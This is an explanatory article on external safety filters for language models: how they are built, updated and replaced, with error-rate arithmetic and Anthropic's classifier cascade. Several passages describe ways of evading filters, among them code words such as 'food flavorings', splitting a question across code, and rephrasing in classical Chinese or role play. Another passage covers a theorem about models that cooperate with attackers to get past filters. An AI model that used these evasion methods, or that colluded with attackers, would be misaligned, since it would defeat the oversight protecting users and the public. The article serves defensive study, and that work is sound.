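# Updating safety filters separately from the language model, and the failures that filter changes introduce

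## What a separate safety filter is and how one is replaced

A safety filter is a program that works beside the large language model in an AI service and checks what users send, what the model answers, or both. If something looks harmful, the filter can block it or redirect the request. Researchers and companies also call it a guardrail, guard model or safety classifier. The language model that writes the answers is called the base model. Someone chatting with ChatGPT mostly deals with a base model and notices the filter only when it blocks something.

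*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of safety filters, defines them as systems outside the model that monitor and control its inputs and outputs without altering its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. An operator can therefore replace the filter without changing the model. In June 2026, three weeks after releasing its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic announced a replacement filter that blocked a recently reported way around the old one in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new filter also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Side effects like this cause much of the difficulty in updating filters.

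### Where the filters came from

Companies first built such filters to moderate online content and hosted them on their own servers. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, described OpenAI's filter, which sorted text into categories such as hate, self-harm and violence. Customers could neither change the rules of these hosted filters nor retrain them. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, criticized both limits and added that none of the tools distinguished between a user asking for something and a model providing it. They fine-tuned a small language model on part of a set of about 14,000 labelled prompts and responses, and Meta released it for anyone to download and modify. Other open guard models followed. *Defensive M2S* (2026) names WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Nemotron among them, and *DARWIN* (2026)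 used six open models as its baselines. Meanwhile, AI laboratories began to run filters alongside their own strongest models. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described Anthropic's in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) described Google's in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, arguing that filters are needed because training a model to refuse is not yet robust enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists filters as one layer of its protection, alongside trained refusals and the later detection of misuse.

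### The path of one request

Suppose a tutoring service helps students with chemistry, and a student asks why two common household cleaners are dangerous to mix. The request first reaches the input filter, which is based on a policy, the written rules on what it should block and allow (Anthropic calls its policies constitutions). Sharma and colleagues give a short example for chemistry that allows explaining the properties of household chemicals and prohibits acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The filter scores the request, perhaps 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The operator has picked a threshold, the score above which the filter acts. With a threshold of 0.8, the student's question goes through.

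AWS's manual *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes a filtering service that Amazon's cloud business sells. The service checks each request against all of the customer's policies in parallel, to save time. If the request triggers a policy, the user gets a message that the customer wrote in advance, and the service discards the base model's work on the request. Otherwise, the service checks the model's answer as well, then releases it unchanged, masks sensitive information in it, or replaces it with the prepared message.

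The base model may decline on its own between the two checks, because its developers trained it to. Users cannot easily tell this apart from a filter's block. Anthropic's programming interface labels both "refusal", and Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* refers developers to a separate category field that shows which filter, if any, was responsible. That field is the first place to look when investigating a complaint about over-blocking, since a filter update will not fix a refusal that comes from the base model.

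The output needs its own check because a harmless question can get a harmful answer. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the model recommends stealing one from the zoo. Llama Guard rates the question safe and classifies the answer as criminal planning.

Many chat services show an answer while the model is still writing it, so it matters when the filter produces its scores. The output filter of Sharma and colleagues produces a new score at every token (a word or a piece of one), and the service cuts the answer off once a score passes the threshold. OpenAI's moderation service returns its scores only once the answer is complete, so OpenAI tells developers to review them before showing the answer to a user. The software around the filter can also fail. When Sharma and colleagues paid outsiders to attack their system, a bug let through up to 128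 tokens after the filter had flagged an answer, which made one report look like a complete defeat of the filter.

What happens after a filter flags a request is a separate choice. The simplest action is to block the request. Anthropic often uses fallback, where a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the company sets fallback for each model and each category of harm. For example, an older model may answer a flagged cybersecurity question, while a request for the model's private reasoning has no recommended fallback. Fallback makes a mistaken flag less disruptive, but the flag can affect more than one message. If the developer has left fallback on, later messages in that conversation go straight to the fallback model for about an hour.

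### Errors and jailbreaks

If the filter blocks the student's question about cleaners, that is a false positive. The false positive rate is the share of harmless traffic that the filter blocks. Markov and colleagues acknowledge that earlier versions of OpenAI's filter classified the words "black women." as hateful with high confidence, and a 2026 thread in the OpenAI Developer Community concerns a maths query flagged for self-harm and violence because of the word "elimination". A false negative occurs when, for example, somebody who wants a restricted chemical gets help by describing the purchase as supplies for a pottery class. The false negative rate is the share of harmful traffic that the filter lets through.

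Some false positives are deliberate. As a safety margin, Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that it considers probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get past. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a launch at which the company knowingly blocked almost all biology questions. A drop in false positives is therefore weak evidence that a filter has become more accurate, since the operator may have decided to accept more risk.

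A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to give help its safeguards should prevent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers told a model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", so the output filter received text that resembled a recipe. In a service with a filter, Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if the filter allows the exchange and the base model still produces harmful content.

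A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests, whereas many jailbreaks unlock only one specific thing. Sharma and colleagues call a jailbreak universal only if it reliably gets detailed answers to the vast majority of queries in a domain. They worry about this kind most because a novice who wants to make a weapon needs help with many steps and usually cannot check whether the answers are correct.

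### What can change while the service runs

The threshold is the easiest part to change because it is a single number. In Kramár and colleagues' notation, the filter flags a request when its score exceeds the threshold τ. Lowering τ requires no training and makes the filter flag more requests, both harmful and harmless. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that their filters would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. AWS instead offers strengths of none, low, medium and high, which customers set separately for requests and answers. Customers can also change the action, for example to one that reports a detection without blocking anything, according to AWS's *GuardrailContentFilterConfig*.

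How fast a new policy takes effect depends on the filter. Llama Guard receives the policy as text with each conversation, so an edit applies from the next request onward, though Llama Guard may follow unfamiliar rules less well than those it was trained on. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also classifies directly from a written policy, but *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* says a dedicated classifier may do better on complex risks. Anthropic's filters learn their policy in training. When the company rewrote its biology policy in 2026, it had to produce new training data and retrain the filter before users saw any difference.

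Replacing the filter's weights means swapping the old filter for a newly trained one. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* announced in 2024 that the company had put a new model, derived from GPT-4o, into its existing moderation service. OpenAI's *Moderations* now lists a dated version of that filter beside a name that ends in "latest", and a developer who uses the second name can get a different filter after an upgrade without changing any code. OpenAI warns that rules that rely on its scores may then need recalibration. A score of 0.8 from the new filter may not mean the same as 0.8 from the old one. AWS periodically and automatically updates the models behind its filters, so a business's filter can change without anyone there deciding to change it. AWS recommends that customers keep testing.

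Changing what the base model itself refuses normally requires new training. On OpenAI's own set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, a gain that OpenAI attributes to new training techniques. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company trained an adjustable refusal boundary into Astra, which it can tighten for users it considers high-risk. OpenAI can adjust this boundary for one account without changing it for others, but creating it required training. Probes, which are small classifiers that read the base model's internal activations instead of its text, are only partly separate from the base model. An operator can retrain a probe without changing the base model, but a new base model has different activations and needs a new probe.

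### Why small changes reach many people

Because harmful requests are rare, even a filter with low error rates can block mostly harmless ones. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones would block 950 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its blocks would be correct.

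The share of blocks that are correct is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the harmful share of traffic, *c* is the share of harmful requests the filter catches, and *f* is the false positive rate. With *p* this small, the result depends mostly on *f*. The table applies the formula to the original filter and three possible replacements.

| Filter | Harmful requests caught | False positive rate | Harmful stopped per day | Harmful missed per day | Harmless blocked per day | Share of blocks that are right |
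|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 0.1% | 950 | 50 | about 10,000 | about 9% |
| Half the false positives, same catch rate | 95% | 0.05% | 950 | 50 | about 5,000 | about 16% |
| Half the false positives, lower catch rate | 85% | 0.05% | 850 | 150 | about 5,000 | about 15% |
| Higher catch rate only | 99% | 0.1% | 990 | 10 | about 10,000 | about 9% |

Halving the false positive rate spares about 5,000 harmless requests a day, but how the operator does it matters. The third row shows what might happen if the operator only raised the threshold on the old filter. The share of correct blocks is nearly as good as in the second row, but the filter misses three times as many harmful requests. The two updates would look identical in an announcement that mentioned only false positives. The last row shows the reverse problem, because the share of correct blocks barely changes even though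 the filter misses 10 harmful requests instead of 50.

The assumed rarity is realistic for some kinds of harm. In the user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful content with threats. At the self-harm rate, a little over a quarter of the original filter's blocks would be correct. The false positive rates are realistic too. Sharma and colleagues measured a 0.38% rise in refusals on live traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues reduced the flag rate of a later system to 0.05%. If nearly all of those refusals and flags were mistaken, a service with 10 million requests a day would block roughly 38,000 harmless requests a day at the first rate and 5,000 at the second.

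These mistaken blocks affect some users more than others. Anthropic warns that legitimate cybersecurity and life-science work can trigger its filters, and people in those jobs send such requests all day. If blocks were spread evenly, a false positive rate of 0.1% would give a person who sends 50 requests a day about a 5% chance of being wrongly blocked on a given day. Because they are not, an increase of 0.05 percentage points in the overall rate may go unnoticed by most users but still interrupt a security engineer's work every day.

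## Deciding whether to keep the filter separate from the model

An operator who wants to stop interrupting that security engineer can retrain the filter or give verified security engineers looser rules. Both options depend on the filter being a separate program. The operator could instead train the base model to judge such requests itself and run no filter. Operators have several reasons for keeping the two separate, some stronger than others.

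### Repairing and withdrawing a filter

A small classifier takes less time to retrain than a large model. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, drawing on their work on the filter of Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company. They write that trained-in refusals are expensive to update because they are part of the model's weights. A guard model can be far smaller than the language model, typically with 0.6 to 9 billion weights. Sangfor's has 1.7 billion, and the company adapts it to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours.

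Training is only part of a repair, though. Anthropic took several weeks to narrow Fable 5's biology filter in the summer of 2026. Besides rewriting the policy and retraining the filter, the company asked internal and external experts for comments and checked that the new version still caught dangerous research. Training the new rules into Fable 5 itself would have required most of the same steps, plus retesting everything customers use the model for, because further training can make a model worse at unrelated tasks such as algebra. A separate filter can withhold an algebra answer, but it doesn't change the model's ability to produce one. It is hard to say how much time a separate filter saves without a case where somebody made the same repair both ways. The fair comparison is with extra training on an existing model, which takes much less time than building a new one.

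Keeping the filter separate can also let a developer launch a model sooner. Anthropic released Fable 5 with a crude biology filter that blocked nearly everything on the subject, and estimates that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Programmers and lawyers got the model early, but people with everyday questions about health or biology had to wait for the August update, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. Even after the update, Fable 5 was not usable for professional biology research.

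A separate filter is also easier to withdraw. If a new filter starts blocking chemistry homework, the operator can restore the old one without changing the base model. If the same mistake were part of a new base model, reverting to the old model would also mean losing the new one's improvements in coding or mathematics.

This only works if the operator has something acceptable to go back to. The old filter still has the weakness that led to the update, and running a dangerous model with no filter may be unacceptable. A company may even lose the use of the whole model while it replaces the filter, as happened with Fable 5. On June 12, 2026, after Amazon researchers had reported a way around the filter, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone. Access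 returned on July 1 with a new filter. Because a legal order caused the suspension, the case is only weak evidence about the engineering.

### Testing the filter by itself

A separate filter that reads text takes in a request or an answer and returns a score, so a tester can run thousands of labelled examples through it without running the base model. People can also inspect the rules before any training starts, which let Anthropic's outside experts comment on the biology policy. Government researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June update. According to Anthropic, they agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong, but an error rate would be more useful to an operator.

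The operator can also run the same base model with and without the filter and compare the results. Anthropic sells one model as Claude Fable 5.1, with strict filters, and as Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser ones. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the strict version scored 55.8% on the coding tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 and the looser one scored 60.9%. The filters therefore lowered the score by about five points, a loss of roughly one in twelve of the tasks that the looser version completed, even though older models took over when a filter was triggered. Some of the gap may be chance.

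Small gaps in scores deserve more suspicion. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores on a scientific benchmark of 74.6% for the strict version of the next model and 75.3% for the looser one, and attributes the difference to safeguards. But when Anthropic ran the same benchmark in September, it reported a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model, so a 0.7-point gap is far too small to distinguish from chance.

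Refusals trained into a model are harder to isolate than a separate filter. GPT-6 Astra refused many more jailbreak attempts than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

Testing the filter alone can also give misleading results. It overstates the danger when the filter misses a harmful request that the base model would have refused anyway, and a test of the input filter understates the danger when an innocent question gets a harmful answer. The operator still has to test the filter and the model together.

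### One model under several sets of rules

The system card published with the June release describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model (Anthropic, 2026). Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and at first only a small number of trusted partners could use it. Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.1 (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026) and version 5.2.

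The group of users who count as trusted has grown since June. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, security professionals can apply for looser filters. The program offered a single level of access until October 2026, when Anthropic replaced it with three. A team now applies for the tier that suits its work and receives what Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls "reduced blocking classifiers", while the public models still block most cybersecurity work. A second program loosens the biology safeguards for life scientists and leaves all the others in place, so a virologist can get help with professional research but would still meet the usual filter when asking for a software exploit.

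OpenAI has also changed the model itself. According to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*, the company released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with a "reduced refusal boundary", to vetted security experts.

| Offer | Who can use it | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | The general public | Filters send penetration testing, exploit writing and life-science research to older or less capable models |
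| Claude Mythos 5.1, security program | Vetted security teams | Looser cybersecurity filters, in three tiers |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, life-science program | Vetted life scientists | Biology safeguards designed for professional research, with the other safeguards unchanged |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security experts | The model itself refuses less |

Training a second version gives the company another model to test and maintain, but that version can be trained to answer requests that the base model may decline. A looser filter only passes those requests on to the base model. To serve specialists through filters alone, an operator needs a base model that is already willing to help them. The public filter then becomes more important, because the base model will decline fewer of the harmful requests that the filter misses. Astra's adjustable refusal boundary is a compromise between a looser filter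 and a second model.

Verified access also bases part of the decision on who is asking rather than on the request itself. The operator has to establish who the customer is and what they intend to do, then keep other people out of the account. OpenAI runs a program for life-science institutions and reviews their biosafety controls, security controls and planned use before granting less restricted access. Companies often know little about their users, as Anthropic's trouble with nationality in June showed.

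Each new set of rules also adds testing. Three tiers across Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 make nine combinations to test, not counting the public versions. A filter update that works for the public could block the malware analysis that a company has promised its verified customers.

### What a second system costs

The base model can start working on a request while an input filter is still checking it, so the user may not notice any delay. The delay from an output filter is harder to hide. If the base model takes 20 seconds to write an answer and the filter needs to see all of it, the user looks at an empty screen for 20 seconds plus the time the filter takes. Scoring the answer token by token avoids most of that wait, but the filter then has to judge unfinished sentences.

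The computation a filter adds depends mainly on its size and on how much text it processes. As a rough guide, a filter with 2 billion weights that processes all the text once adds about 1% to the computation needed to run a model with 200 billion weights, and a filter with 20 billion adds about 10%. Operators therefore have a good reason to choose a small filter, but a small filter is likely to interpret text less accurately than the model it guards.

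Ming and colleagues report that Sangfor's filter had trouble with familiar kinds of harmful requests when they were rewritten in classical Chinese, framed as role play or expressed in mathematical notation. A large base model may easily interpret and answer such a request, even though the request looks nothing like the attacks in the filter's training data. Retraining the filter on a particular form fixes that weakness, but the base model will still be able to process more languages and notations than the filter can.

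A separate filter can also block a request that the model would carry out, or approve one that the base model declines. In OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark where a model operates a computer, Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task in which its safeguards intervened. In everyday use, a block at step 40 of an automated job may waste the previous 39 steps.

Adding a filter means that two systems can fail. How much protection it adds depends on whether they fail on the same requests. Let *r* be the share of harmful requests that the base model refuses and *c* the share that the filter catches. If the two make unrelated mistakes, the share of harmful requests that gets past both is

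(1 − *r*)(1 − *c*).

On OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests. If a hypothetical separate filter caught 95% of them, and the two systems failed independently, about 0.4% would get past both. If the same disguises defeated both systems, the figure could be as high as 5%, and Astra's refusals would add nothing to the filter's protection. Real attackers look for disguises that work on both, so the 0.4% figure is a poor basis for planning.

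The base model's and the filter's error rates on harmless requests mostly add together. If the base model wrongly declines 0.2% of these requests and the filter wrongly blocks 0.1%, up to 0.3% may be refused.

A separate filter protects a model only if whoever controls the server wants the protection. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer can leave the filter out, without needing a jailbreak. Refusals trained into the model come with the weights. People can remove those too with further training, but that takes more effort than leaving out a filter.

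### The theoretical objection

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem that formalizes the worry about weak filters. They consider an untrusted base model with an external input filter. The filter's designers can send the model unlimited test prompts while training the filter, but the filter cannot see the model's weights or internal workings. It must run significantly faster than the model and let ordinary prompts through.

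Take any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, *G*. Ball and colleagues prove, under an assumption from cryptography, that there exist another source of prompts, *G′*, and a model, *M′*, with two properties. Prompts from *G′* can make *M′* produce harmful output, and no filter that runs significantly faster than *M′* can distinguish them from prompts from *G*. In terms of probability, every such filter *F* satisfies

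|Pr[*F* accepts a prompt from *G*] − Pr[*F* accepts a prompt from *G′*]| ≈ 0.

So a filter that accepts 99.9% of the innocent prompts also accepts about 99.9% of the harmful ones. Changing the threshold does not help, because it changes both shares by the same amount.

The assumption is that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle seals a message quickly, but anyone else needs a fixed, much longer time to open it, even with many computers working at once. The proof uses a model that has enough time to open the puzzle and a filter that does not. Nobody has proved that such puzzles exist. The best-known kind relies on the belief that a certain long calculation with very large numbers has no shortcut unless one knows their prime factors. Most cryptographers accept assumptions of this type, and much of internet security depends on them.

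Ball and colleagues also consider a model that cooperates with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key. In that case, no practical filter can recognize the harmful prompts, even if it has more computing power than the model. This result relies on a weaker assumption about cryptography but a much stronger one about the model, because somebody must have built or corrupted it to work with attackers.

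Their result for output filters also covers filters that run for longer than the model. It applies when neither the filter nor the model can check whether an answer is harmful. Their example of an answer that is hard to judge is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognize. This is a large concession because operators mostly use output filters to look for things like weapon instructions, which an expert can recognize. An output filter may therefore catch a harmful answer after the input filter has missed the question, unless the answer is disguised too, like the chemical reagents that were called "food flavorings".

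None of this gives an error rate for everyday traffic. The theorem establishes that a model like *M′* can exist, but Ball and colleagues admit that the one they construct behaves in a contrived way, and they do not show that Claude or ChatGPT behaves like it. A filter could catch 99% or 50% of the jailbreaks that people actually send without contradicting the theorem, so the actual rate has to be measured.

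Ball and colleagues respond to the charge of artificiality by citing the 2016 attack on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, in which thieves stole more than $60 million through a flaw that had once looked like a theoretical curiosity. This precedent is a good reason to keep looking for practical versions of their attack, but it is weak evidence that one exists, because many theoretical curiosities remain theoretical.

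They conclude more broadly that safety cannot come from filters outside the model's internals. For an operator, the result matters most when the base model is suspect, perhaps because it came from an unknown developer or someone tampered with its training data. The result also gives some support to probes, which read the model's internal activations, so the theorem does not apply to them, though it does not show that they work.

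### Training the behaviour into the model

Training the language model itself to refuse avoids several of the problems with filters. It adds no delay from running a second program, and the same model interprets a strangely worded request and decides whether to answer it. The model can also explain why two cleaners are dangerous to mix and decline to go further, whereas a simple filter has to pass or block the whole exchange.

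The drawback of relying on the model alone is that new rules require new training, and all users get the same refusals unless the developer has built in something like Astra's adjustable boundary. Ming and colleagues add that an attacker who gets around the refusals faces no other defence.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google therefore use both a separate filter and a model trained to refuse. For Fable 5, Anthropic reasoned that each protection is imperfect but that together they make misuse very difficult. An operator can sensibly train the base model on rules that rarely change, such as refusing to help build weapons, and use the filter for new jailbreaks and disputed boundaries. Combining them helps most when they fail on different requests, so an operator should be wary of training the filter on the same examples used to teach the base model to refuse.

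### When separation pays

The first consideration is who hosts the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can enforce a filter, but one that publishes the weights cannot make anyone install it, so it should put more of its effort into training.

The decision also depends largely on how often the rules change. If new jailbreaks or complaints arrive every week and a new base model only every few months, a separate filter is the practical way to respond in between. If the rules are stable and the base model already follows them well, the delay and wrongful blocks the filter adds may outweigh the protection. The filter can also only catch harm that is visible in what it reads. Weapon instructions are usually visible, but a hidden bias in a business plan may not be.

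Separate rules for verified users are worth the trouble when the public filter blocks a lot of their work and the operator can reliably check who they are. A hospital with a few hundred known staff is much better suited to this than a free chat service with anonymous accounts.

The tutoring service has an easier decision. If it rents its base model from another company and cannot retrain it, a separate filter is one of the few protections it can change itself. It still needs people to test each change, and it needs a previous version of the filter that it would be willing to run again.

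## Choosing a filter design that can be replaced on its own

The tutoring service will want to change its filter when students complain and its base model when a better one comes out. Ideally, it could change either one without having to change the other. Whether the service can do this depends on what the filter takes as input and how the filter learns the rules.

An operator can train a classifier on labelled text, use a classifier that takes the policy as input at run time, attach a probe to the base model's activations, or add an adapter (a small set of extra weights that lets the base model also act as the filter). These designs differ in what the operator has to redo when the filter or the base model changes.

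### Filters that read text

Most filters are classifiers trained on labelled text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains why they are slow to update. People label thousands of examples under a policy, and the classifier infers the boundary from those labels without receiving the policy. If the policy changes, people must correct the labels and retrain the classifier. But these filters are fast, cheap to run and often accurate.

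Sharma and colleagues sped up the labelling by having language models write the examples. A model that had not been trained to refuse wrote requests for each permitted and prohibited category in the constitution, then wrote harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any refusals. The researchers multiplied the examples through translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques, and added harmless text from contractors to reduce false positives.

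A classifier like this needs only text from the base model, so an operator can put a new base model behind an old filter without retraining anything. The operator should still measure the filter's error rates again, because a new model may write longer or more technical answers than those in the filter's training data.

The second design needs no retraining. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, with about 20 and 120 billion weights. The model takes a policy and a piece of content, reasons about them in writing, and gives a verdict. Developers can read the reasoning to help find which sentence of the policy caused a mistake. *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) describes policies for teenage users that OpenAI published in March 2026 as prompts for the existing model. The tutoring service could try them without training anything.

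OpenAI uses an internal version, called Safety Reasoner, when it launches new models. The company often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks in real use, which would be much slower if each adjustment meant retraining a classifier. But the reasoning takes a lot of computation, up to 16% of the total in some launches. OpenAI therefore uses small classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner reviews, and sometimes lets the review finish after the user has begun to see the answer. It also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate.

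Long policies add to the computation. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), applying the social network Bluesky's rules through a small guard model, Shieldstral, took ten calls per post, one for each type of harm. Newer guard models are designed to avoid some of this work. The one in *LPG* (2026) picks out the relevant rules and assesses only those. The model in *SingGuard* (2026) has a hybrid mode that stops after a one-word verdict if its confidence is high, and a slow mode that goes through the policy rule by rule.

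Operators should also check that the model uses the policy they give it. Meta's Llama Guard 4 classifies content by the categories it was trained on unless the developer explicitly overrides them, so a developer who puts new rules in the wrong place may see no change. Operators can test each policy edit on a few cases whose verdicts it should reverse and a larger set whose verdicts should stay the same.

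An operator can also correct a trained classifier's verdicts with a separate component. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) built a wrapper of a few thousand weights that reads the classifier's internal state, estimates whether its verdict agrees with the operator's policy, and reverses the verdict if it is probably wrong. They tested three classifiers on two datasets. Agreement with the policy, as judged by another language model, rose in all six combinations, with the largest gain from 78.7% to 92.0%. The wrapper caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had missed, but in the worst combination it also blocked 7 more of every 100 harmless items. It only works with a classifier whose internals the operator can read, and the operator has to fit it again after replacing that classifier.

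### Filters that use the base model's own computation

While a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, the activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of learned weights and *b* a constant. The base model computes *h* anyway, so the probe adds very little work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate filter with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

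A probe this simple can fail badly on unfamiliar input. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 14% of these requests in short prompts but 99% in very long prompts, where thousands of harmless tokens diluted the few harmful ones. Training another type of probe on long prompts solved the problem but made training 22 times as expensive. The researchers instead selected a probe that takes the highest score from any stretch of ten tokens. It missed only 3% of the requests in long prompts, though it had trained only on short ones.

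To change a probe's policy, the operator needs new labels and a short new training run. Cunningham and colleagues needed only about a quarter of the examples they had already generated for their text classifiers. The larger problem is that the probe depends on one model's activations.

An adapter has the same dependence. In *LoRA-Guard*, Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues (2024) designed a filter to fit on a phone next to a chat model. They left the chat model's weights unchanged and trained small additional matrices, known as LoRA adapters, plus a final layer that outputs a harm score. The model classifies text when the adapter is on, and switching the adapter off restores the original chat model exactly, so the filter cannot damage its answers.

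An adapter takes much less memory than a separate filter model. Llama Guard adds 6.7 billion weights, while the adapter for Llama 3 8B added 3.4 million in one test. An adapter saves less computation than a probe does, because it changes the model's activations, so the text has to pass through the model a second time.

On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, the Llama 3 adapter scored 0.90 on a standard measure of precision and recall where 1 is perfect. Llama Guard scored 0.81 after full training on the same data. But when Elesedy and colleagues trained the adapter on a different dataset, its ToxicChat score fell to 0.39. The adapter's harm categories are also fixed, so a new policy requires retraining. Changing the base model requires a new adapter too. If the tutoring service rents its base model, it can use neither an adapter nor a probe, because it has no access to the weights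 or activations.

### How Anthropic combined the designs

Large operators often combine several designs. The best-documented example is Constitutional Classifiers++, which Cunningham and colleagues published in January 2026. It replaced Sharma and colleagues' system from a year earlier, which had one classifier for requests and another for answers. The earlier system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

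It also had a structural weakness, because its output classifier read answers without the questions. An attacker could scatter a question through a computer program and ask the model to reassemble it, or tell the model to use code words that made the answer look innocent. Cunningham and colleagues changed the system in three steps.

The researchers began by replacing the input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and then keeps checking the answer in the context of the conversation as the model writes it. If an answer mentions "food flavorings", the classifier has already read what the user meant by the term. The researchers found that their existing input classifier could do this job without special training. In tests with paid attackers, serious failures per attempt fell by about half. However, a larger classifier now had to read every answer, which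 increased the computation for filtering by 50%.

The next step was a cascade. A classifier about a third the size of the larger one screens every exchange and escalates the suspicious ones, around 10% of traffic, to the larger classifier. Compared with running the larger classifier on all traffic, the small one uses about 33% as much compute and the larger one now uses 10%, for a total of 43%. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without much harm, because a flag only leads to a second check. Its misses are more serious, because those exchanges never reach the larger classifier. If the small classifier escalates 98% of harmful exchanges and the larger one catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 93%.

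With other improvements, this version needed 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier. Only part of that reduction came from the cascade, since the updated second-stage classifier alone would have cut the computation to a third.

For the last step, the researchers replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. Training it was awkward because their labels applied to whole exchanges, while the probe had to give a score at every token. Many harmful exchanges start innocently, and ordinary training would have taught the probe to distrust innocent openings. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens to get a smoothed score *z*, then weighted the training error at token *t* by

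*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ) / Σₛ exp(*z*ₛ),

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the exchange. Tokens with low scores get almost no weight, so training does not punish the probe for treating a harmless opening as harmless. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight. This suits a filter that works during writing, because one alarm is enough to stop the answer.

In the finished system, the probe reads every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The final score for those exchanges combines both:

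final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe with an external classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On a set of jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, which is another reason not to let it block anything by itself.

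The table shows the compute and refusal figures that Cunningham and colleagues report for each stage. The baseline is their own rebuilt version of the older two-classifier system.

| System | Computation for filtering (baseline = 100) | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
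| Probe with external classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The finished system needs about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier, which needed the most of any version, and about 29 times less than the older two-classifier system. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at roughly 1% of that needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first version.

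Anthropic describes the fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. But the rebuilt two-classifier system refused only 0.073%, so the new design accounts for at most the drop from 0.073% to 0.05%, which is about a third. Changes in training data, thresholds or the models themselves probably explain much of the rest. The system that uses the least compute also refuses more than the two versions before it. Anthropic calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the figure in the paper covers everything the system flagged, including any correct flags. It comes from a shadow run on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, in which the filter scored live traffic but blocked nothing.

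This system is only partly independent of the base model. If Anthropic replaces Sonnet 4.5, it can keep the external classifier but needs a new probe. It also has to check the escalation threshold, the 0.55 and 0.45 weights and the final threshold, because these all depend on the scale of the probe's scores. If a new probe's scores are one point higher on every exchange, the final scores rise by 0.55 and more harmless requests get blocked. An operator could run the external classifier on all traffic while it prepares the new probe, but the classifier would then use about 18 times as much computation.

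### A new base model under an old probe

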